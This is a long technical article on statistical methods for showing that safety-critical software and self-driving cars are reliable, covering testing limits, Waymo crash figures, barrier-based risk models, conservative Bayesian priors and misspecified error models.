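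A strong prior would reduce the amount of testing needed, but someone has to justify it. In one example, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the budget allows 1,000 hours of testing. The assessor must already be almost fully convinced of the million-hour figure before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found all of it too weak. Even if a development method has succeeded on all ten projects that used it, a uniform prior gives a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail on the next. Debugging helps less and less, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first. In tests of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. A mathematical proof applies to a description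 of the software and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

Another option is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the risk of such a joint failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, their rough upper limit is about 1% per hour.

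Testing whether versions of a program fail independently takes as long as testing the whole system. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably contain no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

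By Butler and Finelli's calculations, testing can still be practical for some systems that rarely receive inputs. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs per second, so a test can't run much faster than real use. But if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for a risk of one in a billion per ten-hour mission falls from over a million years to 16 days.

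Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but these can mislead if the simulation is unrealistic or if the program that checks the results misses failures.

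### Miles without a death

Road traffic is a good test of these arguments because cars drive enormous distances and human drivers provide a benchmark. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. With C for the confidence and R for the probability of getting through one mile without a death, the distance required with no deaths is

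n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are no worse than human drivers, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is a classical calculation, but *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives the same answer to within one mile. An assessor with partial prior knowledge may need far fewer or far more miles.

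The 275 million miles is a minimum, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars were truly 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement with 95% confidence.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The Waymo counts below follow from those percentages:

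| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any, for 95% confidence of being no worse | Expected in 271.3 million miles at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 377 | 0.8 million | 1,024 | 183 |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 21 | 14 million | 58 | 3 |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 3 | No separate figure |

The first two human rates are Waymo's local benchmarks, and the third is the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If the benchmarks are exact and random variation is the only source of error, the 95% interval for the reduction in injury crashes is roughly 79% to 85%. The interval for serious crashes is wider, about 85% to 99%, because it rests on three events, but even its lower end is a large improvement.

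The benchmarks are not exact, and Waymo produced the analysis itself. The analysis raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because police never hear about an estimated 32% of them. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The serious-crash figure is more fragile because Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not get a police report in time. Adding two such cases would raise the count from three to five and lower the reduction from 95% to about 91%. The comparison also excludes freeways and doesn't adjust for the time of day.

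In an outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, examined an earlier part of the record, about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). But in Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than the human one. The two studies count different kinds of crashes over different years, so their percentages needn't match, but both support a large overall reduction in the more frequent harms.

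Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them as a separate category. At the national human rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were 82% lower, about 0.5 would be expected. A record with no deaths would be about 11 times as likely at the lower rate as at the human one, so it would be fairly good evidence for the lower rate. A record with one death would be only twice as likely. The conclusion could therefore depend on a single collision, perhaps one that another driver caused.

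This may change fairly soon. No more than one death in 435 million miles would be enough for 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. A fleet whose true death rate is 82% below the human rate has about a 79% chance of achieving this. Quartz (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles through March, so Waymo is adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter and could reach 435 million in about a year. Demonstrating a small improvement, or measuring the death rate precisely, would take much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring a rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

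These calculations all assume a single, fixed failure probability, but Waymo's total combines many software releases, cities and conditions. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept a constant rate as a first approximation, for instance if simple backup systems keep the overall risk steady while the learned parts change. Waymo uses a safety case, rather than its crash record, to decide beforehand whether a new release is safe enough. It later uses the record to check whether that process worked.

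### Counting barrier failures

Runway excursions are as hard to count as road deaths, because a reasonably safe fleet will have almost none. Denney and Pai instead count failures of "barriers", the safeguards meant to prevent an excursion. Barriers fail much more often than excursions occur, so a modest number of operations provides some evidence.

The example is an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway, at dusk and in poor visibility. In the diagram for this case, a controller malfunction or centreline markings that the camera can't see can lead to the hazard, which is that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. The hazard can then lead to an excursion. There are four barriers between the causes and the hazard: run-time monitoring, a backup controller, redundancy, and a "perception failover" that disengages the neural network. Emergency braking is the last barrier, between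 the hazard and the excursion. The integrity of a barrier is the probability that it works in the given conditions.

A safety indicator combines something to count, a threshold, and an amount of use. The top-level indicator in the example allows at most one runway excursion in a million taxi operations. It is a weak test on its own because a fleet with twice the permitted risk would still pass about 41% of the time.

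The overall target also has to be divided among operating contexts. If 10% of taxi operations take place on wet runways at dusk, Denney and Pai change the indicator for that context to one excursion in 100,000 operations. A million operations include 100,000 of this kind, so this risk alone adds up to one in a million overall and leaves no allowance for the other 90%. To meet the target, the risks of all the contexts, weighted by how often each occurs, must add up to no more than one in a million.

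Barriers also have indicators. For the perception failover, which worked in 75% of its flight tests, the threshold is at most two failures in ten taxi operations. Such a small sample produces many false alarms, because a barrier that still worked 75% of the time would fail more than twice in about 47% of such samples.

### Practical drift

Practical drift is the gradual loss of safety margins as people adapt a system to everyday demands. Denney and Pai compare it to drivers keeping up with traffic that exceeds the speed limit. On most days nothing happens, which makes the habit seem safe. Similarly, an operator might wait a little longer before disengaging the neural network, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner.

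In their worked example, an operator makes this change, and the perception failover then fails in 4 of 10 operations. They count failures against the original requirement because a looser definition would hide the effect of the change. They lower the barrier's estimated integrity and also take the four failures as evidence that the markings were hard to see on four occasions, which raises the estimated probability of that problem from 0.05 to about 0.067. Together, these updates raise the calculated risk of an excursion from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 operations, giving a risk ratio (the new risk divided by the old) of 1.49.

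Most of that increase comes from the markings. Poor markings are now a third more likely, while the barrier's failure probability has risen by only a seventh, from 0.25 to 0.286. The ratio therefore combines a change in the operator's practice with a change in the estimated conditions. Four failures in ten is also weak evidence that the barrier has declined, since an unchanged barrier would fail at least four times in ten about 22% of the time.

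The counts are hard to reconcile. The barrier's update assumes the barrier was needed in all ten operations, but the update for the markings assumes it was needed in only four. If poor markings were the only reason to use the barrier, it either failed all four times it was needed or was needed all ten times. The risk from poor markings would then rise by a factor of about 1.8 or 2.2, compared with about 1.5 under the published updates.

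In the next step, the operator allows the aircraft to stray further from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later. Denney and Pai suppose, without giving the data, that the integrity of the braking is now about 0.96. The calculated risk rises to about 24 in 100,000, about 15 times the original figure. If nothing else in the model has changed, the original integrity must have been about 0.996, so a drop of less than four percentage points has made braking failures ten times as common.

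The accident record would hardly show this change. At the original risk, the chance of 1,000 operations without an excursion is about 98%, and at 15 times that risk it is still about 79%. The barrier record is much more informative, because the expected number of failures in 100 uses of emergency braking rises from 0.4 to 4. Denney and Pai suggest tracking the risk ratio over time, so that a steady rise can serve as a warning before an accident happens.

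The absolute risks deserve less trust than the trend. Denney and Pai assume that the original risk of 1.6 in 100,000 meets the safety target, but it exceeds even the generous limit of one in 100,000 for this context. Their software also uses only the average value for each barrier, ignoring the uncertainty around it. More fundamentally, the model can produce a very low risk by combining the moderate failure probabilities of several barriers. If it multiplies them, it must assume that the barriers fail independently, which Butler and Finelli said nobody could establish by testing. Poor visibility could defeat several barriers at once, just as fog could affect several monitors.

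## How can the result avoid depending on an arbitrary prior?

Most of the calculations for failure counts so far start from a uniform prior, which is convenient but hard to defend. Before any testing, it gives a probability of only one in 100,000 that the failure probability is below one in 100,000. Engineers who believed that would have little reason to test the system. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a complete prior, then calculates the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

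### Why the prior matters when failures are rare

The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the uniform prior, is a Beta distribution that acts like adding half an imaginary failure and half an imaginary success to the data. After n trials without a failure, the mean failure probability is about 1/n with the uniform prior and about 1/(2n) with the Jeffreys prior. After 100 failures, the two means differ by only about half a percent, because the real failures far outnumber the imaginary ones.

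Safety engineers usually observe few or no failures. If a system gets through 100,000 trials without a failure, the uniform prior gives 63% confidence that its failure probability is below one in 100,000, and the Jeffreys prior gives 84%. The test record gives no reason to prefer either answer. Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a complete prior because it looks plausible or simplifies the mathematics adds assumptions that the assessor can't justify, and that these can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions.

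### Finding the worst prior

In the simplest version, the assessor makes one statement: "I have confidence a that the failure probability is at most b₁." (These letters are unrelated to the a and b of the Beta distribution.) The number b₁ is usually the developers' target, such as one in a million. The assessor bases the confidence a on evidence from before the trials, such as design reviews, laboratory tests and experience with similar systems. After n trials without a failure, the assessor wants to know how confident to be that the failure probability is at most b, a less demanding limit such as one in 100,000.

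Infinitely many priors agree with the assessor's statement. They all put a total probability of a on values up to b₁ and 1 − a on values above it, but they spread these amounts differently. A system with failure probability p gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. This is enough to find the worst prior:

- All values up to b₁ satisfy the claim. A clean record supports the largest of them least, so the worst prior puts all of a at b₁.
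- Values between b₁ and b also satisfy the claim, so the worst prior puts nothing there. Among the values above b, a clean record counts least against the smallest, so all of 1 − a goes just above b.

Only two possibilities remain, and Bayes' rule gives

confidence that p ≤ b = a(1 − b₁)ⁿ / [a(1 − b₁)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose a is 0.9 and the system gets through 83,000 trials without a failure. A system at the target of one in a million would do this with probability 0.92, and a system at the limit of one in 100,000 with probability 0.436. The confidence is therefore 0.9 × 0.92 / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.436), or 95%. Other values of a give these requirements:

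| Prior confidence a in the target | Clean trials for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 571,000 |
| 0.5 | 327,000 |
| 0.8 | 173,000 |
| 0.9 | 83,000 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

A uniform prior requires about 300,000 trials, so the conservative method needs fewer whenever a is above about 0.56. It can need fewer because the assessor uses evidence that the uniform prior leaves out. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula to assess whether self-driving cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that they are no worse. With 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million miles. The classical calculation gives 275 million.

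The advantage disappears for limits close to the target. For a limit of 1.1 in a million, an assessor with a = 0.9 needs about 7.5 million clean trials, compared with 2.7 million with a uniform prior. For a limit stricter than the target, confidence stays at zero however much testing the assessor does, because the worst prior can put all of the probability a between the limit and the target, where the claim is false.

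The worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose a is 0.9, the target is one in a million, and there have been 1,000 clean trials. The lowest confidence in a limit of one in 100,000 comes from a prior that puts the doubtful 10% just above that limit, which makes the average failure probability about two in a million. The highest possible average comes from a prior that puts the 10% near one in 1,000, and it is about 40 in a million. Someone who reused the first prior for the second question would underestimate this average by a factor of about 20. Zhao and colleagues warn against this mistake because it always makes the system look safer.

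The formula assumes that trials are independent, an assumption that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes.

### After a failure

When the record contains a failure, the assessor also has to state a minimum failure probability. Without one, the worst prior could put all of *a*, the prior probability of meeting the target, on a failure probability of zero. A single failure would then permanently reduce confidence in meeting the target to zero. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail however good the software is.

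Even with this minimum, a failure straight after 83,000 clean trials cuts the confidence in the example with a = 0.9 from 95% to about two in a billion. The worst prior now puts all of a at the minimum failure probability, 10⁻¹⁵, where a failure is almost impossible, so the failure is very strong evidence against that value. Getting back to 95% takes about 2.4 million trials in total with no more failures, or about one million if the minimum is 10⁻⁹. The number of trials required therefore depends on the minimum, which few assessors could estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

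The difference is smaller in one of Zhao and colleagues' road examples. If one death has occurred, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles of driving to support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, while a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion.

Assessors can make the result less extreme by stating more beliefs. For example, an assessor can divide the possible failure probabilities into any number of intervals and give a probability for each. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses these beliefs to derive the worst-case probability that the software will handle the next m demands without a failure. As the intervals get narrower, this worst case approaches the result of ordinary Bayesian inference with a complete prior.

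Salako and Muhammad's comparison with the uniform prior shows how much the unexamined details of a prior can matter. An assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 clean demands to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. Their conservative calculation kept only three facts about that prior: how much probability it gives to a failure rate below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The requirement rose to 46,861 demands. The smaller number is justified only if the prior really is flat within each interval.

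Once a failure has occurred, this question also needs at least three intervals. The worst prior puts all of the lowest interval's probability on a failure rate of zero, which the observed failure rules out, and all of the highest interval's probability on a failure rate of one, where the system always fails. Any chance of future success must therefore come from an interval between them, with limits on both sides.

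### When the record omits the type of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) showed that this method can be too optimistic when failure records lack detail. Its example is a monitor that checks each action a self-driving car proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous action (a missed hazard). Records often don't show which failure occurred. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to tell whether it was a false alarm.

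Write P for the probability of a false alarm and Q for the probability of a missed hazard, so the failure probability is P + Q. If the record gives only the total number of failures, k, its probability is proportional to

(P + Q)ᵏ × (1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If it shows k₁ false alarms and k₂ missed hazards, the probability is proportional to

P^k₁ × Q^k₂ × (1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With no failures, both expressions reduce to (1 − P − Q)ⁿ, so the missing detail has no effect.

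After one failure, the results can be very different. In the published example, the assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most about one in nine billion. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, which supports 95% confidence in a slightly weaker limit, and then fails once. Getting back to 95% takes this many further decisions without a failure:

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
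|---|---|
| Only that one failure occurred | About 9 billion |
| Its type, and a minimum probability for each type | About 10 trillion |
| Its type, but only a minimum for the total | No number is enough |

Recovery can be impossible if, for example, the failure was a missed hazard and the assessor can give a minimum only for the total. A monitor that meets the target might then produce only false alarms. The worst prior puts all of a on that possibility, which the missed hazard rules out. If the assessor can also justify a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type of failure, a missed hazard is extremely unlikely in a good monitor but still possible, so recovery can happen but takes a very long time.

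The factor of a thousand comes from an extreme case. A monitor that only just met the target would on average have failed about 98 times in 900 billion decisions. In the earlier example, with a target of one in a million and a limit of one in 100,000, knowing the type of the failure would raise the required number of trials only from about 2.4 million to about 2.6 million. The impossible case is more worrying in practice because it can arise after a record of any length.

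A "conservative" method can be optimistic here because its guarantee covers only the evidence and the model that the assessor puts in. Given only the total number of failures, no prior that fits the assessor's beliefs can give a lower confidence than the method does. But the assessor might have been less confident after learning the types of failure, so the result is correct for what the assessor knows but doesn't show how much confidence a fuller record would justify.

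Salako and Muhammad offer an inequality as a remedy. Write C(k) for the worst confidence based on the total, and C(k₁, k₂) for the worst confidence based on a particular combination of types. Then

C(k) ≥ the smallest of C(0, k), C(1, k − 1), …, C(k, 0)

This holds because, for any single prior, the confidence given the total is a weighted average of the confidences given each combination, and an average can't be below the smallest value in it. So an assessor who doesn't know the types can calculate the lowest confidence for each combination, of which there are three with two failures, and report the lowest of these. But if the assessor can justify only a minimum for the total, the lowest value is zero after any failure. The remedy is then safe but useless, so the engineers need better records or evidence about each type of failure.

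### Separating operating conditions

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) makes a similar objection about driving conditions. The usual model uses the same accident probability for every mile. Popov's alternative uses a separate probability for each of five kinds of driving conditions and also updates the share of driving in each.

In an invented example, five cars drive 500 miles without an accident, 127 of those miles in the most dangerous conditions. This lowers the estimated risk in those conditions from 6.6 to 4.7 accidents per 1,000 miles. But the model also raises the expected share of driving in those conditions from 10% to 23%, so the average risk rises from about 2.3 to about 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles, even though there were no accidents. The conservative formula can't give such a result, because accident-free miles never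 lower the confidence it gives.

Popov reports that the conservative method was clearly more optimistic than the model with separate conditions. Part of that difference comes from an error in the calculation. Popov's prior gives 41% confidence in a limit of two accidents per 1,000 miles, and the calculation uses this figure as if it were confidence in a limit of one per 1,000, for which the prior gives only 2.8%. The last column below corrects this by putting the 41%, and likewise the 82% for the higher limit, where the worst prior puts them:

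| Limit per 1,000 miles | Before the 500 miles | Separate conditions | Conservative, published | Conservative, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 accidents | 41% | 36% | 54% | 41% |
| 3 accidents | 82% | 76% | 93% | 82% |

The conservative method is still the more optimistic of the two, but by about five percentage points instead of 17 or 18. The remaining difference depends on whether the test miles represent future driving. If the testers deliberately chose difficult roads, the high share of dangerous miles is not evidence of where customers will drive.

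Popov also makes the opposite criticism, doubting that a method so sensitive to accidents is useful in practice. With two accidents in the 500 miles, the conservative confidence in the limit of two per 1,000 falls to about 0.003%, while the model with separate conditions gives 34%. The conservative figure is so low because the assessor has stated so little. If they also state the 2.8% probability that Popov's prior gives to a risk below one per 1,000, the worst prior can no longer put the whole 41% on almost perfect cars, and the conservative confidence rises to about 15%.

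Salako and Muhammad reply that the method would have been conservative in Popov's comparison if its model had included the driving conditions. This answers the mathematical objection, but assessors must still decide which details matter before they can rely on the method to be conservative.

### Staged deployment

A company that wants to put ten cars on the road next month needs to know how likely those cars are to operate safely through the month, but it may not need to prove a failure probability of one in a billion. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative inference to answer this kind of question. In "confidence bootstrapping", a small fleet operates first, and its safe operation justifies a larger one.

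Their basic version suits a system simple enough to have no dangerous design faults at all. Suppose the assessor is 92% confident of this, so the failure probability is zero with probability 0.92. The worst prior puts the other 8% on the single failure probability that does most damage to the forecast. A very low one would hardly threaten the coming period, and a high one would probably have caused a failure already. For a future period five times as long as the past one, the worst value gives a faulty system a 69% chance of having survived the past and a 16% chance of surviving the future. The probability of a future without accidents is then

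(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69 × 0.16) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69) ≈ 95%

The past record therefore supports 95% confidence in operating safely for five times as long in the future, a period the three researchers call the confidence horizon. With a uniform prior, the chance of operating safely for that long would be only about one in six.

The required prior confidence rises with the length of the horizon:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for 95% |
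|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

For long horizons, almost all the final confidence comes from the prior. The method is most helpful for short steps, where a moderate prior and a short record are enough.

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If the number of vehicles increases at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. A horizon of k times past operation then lasts √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the fleet has been running. For k = 5 this is about 1.45, so after a year of safe operation the horizon extends nearly a year and a half ahead.

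In one example, five vehicles for a restricted site run for two years and accumulate 120 vehicle-months. The horizon is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five vehicles. But if the company then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon from falling below 15.4 months. A company can use such calculations to choose how fast to expand.

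Staging can make it more likely that a fault appears while the fleet is small, when the company can still stop and fix it, but it doesn't make a faulty system safe. If the assessor's 92% is right, the chance of ever having an accident caused by a design fault is at most 8%, however the fleet grows. The first vehicles have no operating record, so the decision to run them depends entirely on the prior.

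Few people would claim that a car full of learned components might have no dangerous faults. For such cars, Bishop and colleagues suggest an approximation for the early months. An assessor might be 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres. At that rate, the chance of an accident over 100 vehicle-months of 10,000 km each is about 1%, which is close enough to zero. To have 90% confidence in each new step, the company can run one car for a month, three for the next month and nine for the third. Those 13 vehicle-months without an accident would support another 39, or a little over four months with nine cars. The approximation soon fails for a large fleet, because even a very low accident rate produces accidents over enough kilometres.

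The horizon applies only while the vehicles and the way they are used stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends conservative inference to a new context.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

A sceptic could say that this method just replaces an arbitrary curve with an arbitrary number. In the first table, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the number of clean trials needed by 244,000, and setting it to 0.95 removes the need for trials. A developer who is short of time therefore has a reason to prefer the higher number.

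The remaining doubt matters just as much, because it can account for nearly all of the risk, as it did for the 95% confident assessor in the earlier example. In a similar example from Strigini (2025), 10% of new airliner types are far more dangerous than the rest. Halving that share would halve the risk to a passenger on a new type, but making the other types safer would barely change it.

One approach is sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation for every value of a that someone could reasonably defend. If those values run from 0.8 to 0.9, the engineers can plan for the 173,000 trials needed at 0.8, rather than the 83,000 needed at 0.9, without settling the exact value. If they run from 0.5 to 0.95, the number of trials needed ranges from 327,000 to none, and the engineers need better evidence before they can rely on a. For a given target and limit, the lowest defensible a is always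 the cautious choice.

Formal elicitation can narrow that range. Experts follow a set procedure that turns their judgement into probabilities, for instance by saying how surprised they would be by particular successes and failures, given what they know of the design and its testing. The American nuclear risk study NUREG-1150 used it for quantities with too little experimental or analytical evidence. Salako and Muhammad explain that elicitation aims to make judgements transparent, repeatable and less biased, and that there is no objectively correct prior to discover. It also can't remove real disagreement. For the 12 nuclear safety experts in the earlier example, any single value of a would have misrepresented some of them.

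Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the track record of similar systems. A perfect record across ten systems would support a value of only about 0.92 for a, as in the earlier example of ten successful projects. The assessor would also have to know that all ten systems had met their target. For a target of one in a million, that takes about three million trials without a failure for each system, far more than a high a is supposed to save. The approach is more practical for simple safety systems that have been in service for decades than for a new neural network.

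In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how even expensive assessments can be badly wrong. They argue that risk assessments should explicitly include doubt about their own correctness. Conservative inference expresses this doubt as a number, 1 − a, which a regulator can question directly. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the best way to derive this number from many different kinds of evidence is still an open problem.

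## What happens when the assumed error model is wrong?

Conservative inference protects an assessor from a badly chosen prior, but it still assumes that the observation model is correct. With a learned component, that assumption is often less reliable than the prior, because engineers estimate the error rates from one set of images and the aircraft then encounters different ones. Bayes' rule does not reveal the problem, because it divides belief only among the possibilities in the model, and their probabilities add up to 100% even if none of them is true.

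### Overcounted and misread evidence

The sensor in the runway example reports "centre" 90% of the time when the aircraft is in the centre and 20% of the time when it is at the edge. Suppose the two positions are equally likely and the sensor reports "centre" three times in a row. If the reports are independent, the probability that the aircraft is in the centre is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.2³) = 0.729 / 0.737, or about 98.9%.

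But three frames taken within a second, in the same light, may be near copies, so the second and third add almost no evidence. If the three reports count as one, the chance of not being at the edge is only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 81.8%. That leaves an 18% chance of being at the edge, about 17 times what the first calculation gives.

The error rates themselves can also be wrong. If fog raises the rate of false "centre" reports at the edge from 0.2 to 0.6, a single report supports only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. A program that uses the clear-weather table and assumes independence will output 98.9% in all four of these situations:

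| Conditions | Three independent reports | Three near copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98.9% | 81.8% |
| Fog | 77.1% | 60% |

Even weak correlation between errors greatly reduces how much evidence many readings provide. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of n readings is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 readings provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones.

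### The least bad wrong answer

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) points out that more data usually reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally doesn't correct a wrong observation model. Suppose the aircraft is at the edge in fog, so that 60% of the reports are "centre" and 40% are "edge". If the program still uses the clear-weather table, each "centre" report multiplies the odds that the aircraft is in the centre by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each "edge" report divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. After 60 "centre" reports and 40 "edge" reports, the odds are about 1,170 to 1, so the program assigns a 99.9% probability to the aircraft being in the centre.

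Neither possibility in the model fits these reports. The centre should produce 90% "centre" reports and the edge should produce 20%. The posterior goes to whichever is closer to the observed 60%, where the measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(θ) = Σ p₀(y) × log [p₀(y) / p_θ(y)]

Here p₀(y) is the true probability of reading y, p_θ(y) is its probability under possibility θ, and the sum runs over all possible readings. With natural logarithms, D is 0.311 for the centre and 0.382 for the edge, so updating favours the centre.

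*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior ends up confined to the closest possibilities. If several are equally close, it may never settle on one. In the fog example, the two positions would be equally close if about 58% of the reports were "centre", and the program could then keep swinging between near certainty of one and near certainty of the other. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to much richer models and derived how fast the posterior concentrates.

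Chance still matters in short runs. In the fog example, the program has about a 62% chance of favouring the wrong position after 100 independent reports, and about a 90% chance after 1,000. These figures are for a fixed position. A filter that allows for movement always leaves some probability on other positions, and the three-state filter never assigns more than about 99% to the centre. A long-run failure probability is a fixed quantity, so confidence in a wrong value for it can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

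When the unknown is a continuous quantity, the posterior can have the wrong width as well as the wrong centre. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that with n independent readings and a smooth model, the posterior approaches a Gaussian with

mean = θ̂ₙ and variance = 1 / (nV)

where θ̂ₙ is the best-fitting value and V is the curvature of D at its lowest point. But if engineers repeated the whole experiment many times, the best-fitting value would vary with variance S / (nV²), where S is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood. The two variances agree when the model is correct, because S then equals V. Otherwise a 95% credible interval can contain the least bad answer far more or far less than 95% of the time.

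Suppose a model assumes that position errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m when it is really 1 m. Only 67% of its 95% intervals then contain the value that its estimate approaches as readings accumulate. This holds for a hundred readings or a million, because the variance the model calculates and the actual variance of its estimate shrink at the same rate. If fog also shifts every reading 0.4 m to the left, the estimate approaches a value that is 0.4 m off, and more readings only narrow the intervals around it.

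Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a model which assumes Gaussian errors can still find the correct average relationship between two quantities when the errors are not Gaussian. A wrong error distribution may therefore not matter to an engineer who needs only the average position. An assurance measure also depends on the spread and the tails, so this result is less helpful there.

### When a clean record becomes suspicious

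Failure counts have the same problem as repeated camera frames if the trials influence one another or share a hidden cause. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt independence without having to reject it. Their model has two unknowns, the failure probability x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The probability of n trials without a failure is

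(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the trials are independent and the probability of passing all n of them reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every trial has the same outcome as the one before, so the probability is 1 − x for any n. A system that fails one time in 10,000 would then pass every test with probability 0.9999.

This changes the earlier example of conservative inference, in which an assessor was 90% confident that a system met its target of one failure in a million and wanted to support a limit of one in 100,000. Suppose the assessor now gives a 1% probability to perfect correlation. The worst prior puts that 1% on a system just above the limit, and the confidence becomes

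0.9 × (1 − b₁)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − b₁)ⁿ + 0.09 × (1 − b)ⁿ + 0.01 × (1 − b)]

with b₁ as the target and b as the limit. The results are:

| Trials without a failure | Independence certain | 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 83,000 | 95% | 94.4% |
| 440,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 3 million | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 4.5 million | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

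Confidence rises at first because the clean record rules out bad systems with independent failures. As the record grows, independence becomes a poor explanation for it. A system that just met the target would get through ten million independent trials without a failure only once in about 22,000 attempts, while a perfectly correlated system would almost certainly do so. The small initial doubt, that a failure makes the next one more likely, therefore ends up with nearly all the probability. Salako and Zhao prove that in their setting conservative confidence eventually falls to zero, however small this doubt is at the start. The opposite doubt, that a failure makes the next one less likely, had no visible effect on their results when the tests produced no failures.

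Ordinary testing mistakes can make test results perfectly correlated. If all the test inputs are easy, or the program that checks the results can't detect a failure, the system will pass every time. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish this from real reliability. Engineers need a different kind of evidence, which they can get, for example, by planting known faults and checking whether the test setup reports them.

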